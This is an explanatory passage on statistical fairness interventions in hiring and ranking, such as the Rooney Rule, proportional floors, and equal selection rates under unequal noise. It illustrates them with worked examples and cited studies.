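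The same assumption affects the method for estimating bias from past hires. Suppose a firm has hired one person a year for 20 years from equally large groups, and four of the 20 came from the minority. The best estimate of β is 2 if δ is 1, and about 1.4 if δ is 3. As with the panel's comparisons, the record isn't enough to tell whether the minority was hired less often because of bias or lower potential.

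The rule only gets someone an interview, so a manager determined not to hire from a group can interview one of its members and still reject them. In the NFL, the share of African-American coaches rose from 6% to 22% between 2002 and 2006, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much of that increase the rule caused. The league raised the requirement to two minority candidates in 2020. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020) describes another possible benefit, that panels may learn to judge minority candidates more accurately by interviewing more of them.

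### Minimum shares throughout a ranking

Reserving a place guarantees that one person from the group is included, but a long ranking can still put the rest of the group at the bottom. *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2020) studies a minimum that applies at every position. For a fixed share α, the first k places must include at least α × k members of the undervalued group, whatever the value of k.

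If both groups' skill comes from the same distribution, a group's expected share of a correct shortlist is its share of the applicants. With 300 men and 100 women, a correct ranking has five women in its top 20 on average, but the standard deviation is about 1.9, so many correct rankings will have only three or four. A strict floor of five would change those rankings even if the panel had no bias. The significance test in FA*IR is more tolerant and would require three, before any adjustment for testing many positions.

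Suppose there are 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with skill spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. A firm wants to pick 100 people, but its panel rates each woman at half her true skill. No woman is rated above 0.5, so the panel picks the top 100 men, whose average skill is 0.95. If at least half of those picked must be women, the panel picks the top 50 men and the top 50 women, and the average skill rises to 0.975.

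The firm can set a floor without knowing the size of the bias. A floor is also harder to undermine than adding points to scores, because a hostile judge could score one group so low that the added points make no difference. But a floor, like a constant correction, keeps the panel's order within each group, so the reserved places may not go to the most skilled women.

Celis and colleagues also prove that some set of floors would restore the best ranking even if the groups differ in skill, as long as everyone in a group suffers the same proportional bias. But if the groups do differ, the right floors depend on the latent skills, which nobody knows. Assuming equal skill across groups makes it possible to set the floors without that knowledge.

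They also tested minimum shares of women using the 2009 exam scores. Men averaged 30.8 points with a standard deviation of 51.8, and women averaged 21.2 with a standard deviation of 39.3. In one simulation, they assumed that the exam understated women's ability and raised the women's scores until the two averages matched. They then filled 10,000 places under different minimum shares. Minimums between 11% and 19.4% improved the average quality of those admitted, and 15% improved it most.

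Women were about a quarter of the candidates, but a proportional floor of 25% would have been too high even though the averages were equal, probably because men's scores were still more spread out. Only about one candidate in 38 could get a place, and a larger share of men than of women had extremely high scores. Someone who sets a proportional floor for a very selective decision therefore has to assume that the groups are equal at the top, not only on average.

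In 2018 the Indian institutes instead added seats for women until women held at least 14% of the places in each programme, without reducing the number open to men. In the simulation, this produced a lower average quality than a floor that admitted the same number of people. But the scheme was also meant to avoid taking places from men, which average quality does not measure.

Some people belong to more than one undervalued group. Celis and colleagues model this by multiplying the biases, so a panel that rates women at 0.8 times their true skill, and Black candidates at 0.8 times theirs, rates Black women at 0.64 times theirs. A firm can meet a minimum for women and a minimum for Black candidates without choosing any Black women. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) extends the model to minimums for combinations of groups, such as Black women.

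### Groups judged with unequal noise

A panel can be right about both groups on average and still judge one of them less precisely, perhaps because it has seen fewer people like them. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, study this case. Each person's latent skill W comes from the same normal distribution, and the panel sees

estimate = W + σ_G × ε

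where ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and σ_G is the size of the noise for group G. Noise makes some people look much better than they are and others much worse. If the firm wants fewer than half of the applicants and simply takes the highest estimates, it will choose too many from the group it judges less precisely.

Suppose skill has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and there are 1,000 people in each group. The panel judges one group perfectly, but its scores for the other group contain noise with a standard deviation of 1. The firm wants 200 people.

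| Policy | Chosen from the noisy group | Chosen from the other group | Average skill of those chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest estimates | 138 | 62 | 1.39 |
| Equal selection rates | 100 | 100 | 1.50 |
| Best possible, if the firm knows the noise | 62 | 138 | 1.53 |

Emelianov and colleagues prove that equal selection rates beat taking the highest estimates in this model, unless the firm selects exactly half of the applicants, in which case the two policies give the same result. Equal rates come close to the best policy here, and the firm can apply them without knowing which group it judges less precisely.

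If the noisy group is the disadvantaged one, equal rates reduce its places from 138 to 100. An employer who takes the estimates at face value will pick too many people from the noisy group. One who allows for the noise will trust a high estimate less and pick few, as in the last row. This is why, as noted earlier, an imprecise test for women leads an employer who wants only the very best to pick mostly men.

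Equal rates are less certain to help when the firm interviews a shortlist and learns each candidate's true skill before the final choice. In one example, the firm hires 10% of applicants and one group's noise is far larger than the other's. Equal rates on the shortlist help if it includes less than about 20% of applicants or more than half. In between, they lower quality by no more than 2% in the settings the researchers tried. They can also widen the gap in final hires, so a firm should track each group's share of hires as well as interviews.

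Whether the groups are equally skilled matters here too. When Emelianov and colleagues added noise to the Indian exam scores, selecting men and women at equal rates raised the quality of those selected by up to about 30% if the noise was much larger for women. If the noise was similar for both sexes and there were few places, equal rates lowered quality by around 2%, because more men had very high recorded scores.

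### When bias varies within a group

Bias and unequal noise can occur together. In the simulation by Ahnert and colleagues, personal bias varies, and that variation works like extra noise. If a firm added back exactly the average bias, the unprivileged group would hold on average between 22 and 23 of the top 40 places instead of 20, so a correction that is right on average can go slightly too far at the top.

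The same reasoning applies to individuals, such as the candidate from a poor family whose perceived skill of 0.2 becomes 1.3 after the correction, and whose rival is at 0.9. Suppose latent skill has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, the bias has a standard deviation of 0.5 around its average, and the panel judges the rival accurately. Someone who looks strong after the correction has probably suffered less bias than average, so the best estimate of this candidate's skill is 1.12, not 1.3. The chance that the candidate is more skilled than the rival is about 69%.

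Singh, Kempe and Joachims argue in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* that a decision should reflect that uncertainty. Under their strictest standard, a person with a 69% chance of being the better candidate should have a 69% chance of getting the place, which would mean a weighted lottery. They acknowledge that a lottery feels more natural for repeated, low-stakes decisions than for a single job. Their other advice is easier to follow. A firm should write down how likely it thinks each level of merit is, given a person's scores and background, instead of adding an arbitrary number of points. Others can then dispute the assumption directly.

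### Signs of too much or too little correction

A firm that equalises the groups' average scores will always find them equal afterwards, so equal averages can't show whether the correction was the right size. To check the size, the firm needs some people whose skill it knows from other evidence, such as a day's trial work or the records of past employees. It can put their files through the same panel and correction, then compare the corrected scores with that evidence.

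*Dissatisfaction Induced by Pairwise Swaps* (Fabris, Silvello and colleagues, 2023) describes a measure that counts how often a ranking places members of group A below less deserving members of group B, and how often it does the same with the groups reversed. Unlike the error difference, this shows which group the mistakes between groups favour. Suppose the corrected ranking puts the poorer candidate lower in 30 of 100 pairs where that candidate did better in the trial, and puts the richer candidate lower in 10 of 100 pairs where the richer candidate did better. The correction has probably not gone far enough. If the numbers were reversed, it would probably have gone too far. The measure gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking, where most people look.

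If the corrected group is overrepresented at both the top and the bottom, the cause may be uneven bias or imprecise judging, and adding more points will not fix either. A firm should also expect some variation from chance. If two groups of 200 are equally skilled, each will hold 20 of the top 40 places on average, but 17 or 23 would not be surprising. Thirty would be surprising, though it could still reflect a real difference in skill.

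The right correction can also change over time. If a panel learns to judge a group better and its average bias shrinks from −1.1 to −0.6, a firm that keeps adding 1.1 will overrate the group by 0.5. Recalculating the gap will reveal the change if the applicants' skill has stayed the same. But the gap will also shrink if stronger members of the group have started to apply, and the firm would then be wrong to reduce the correction.

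The firm can later check the correction by comparing the job performance of the people who got in only because of it with that of the lowest-ranked people chosen from the other group. If the first group usually does better, the correction was probably too small. If they usually do worse, it may have been too large, or their managers may be judging them by the same customs as the panel did.
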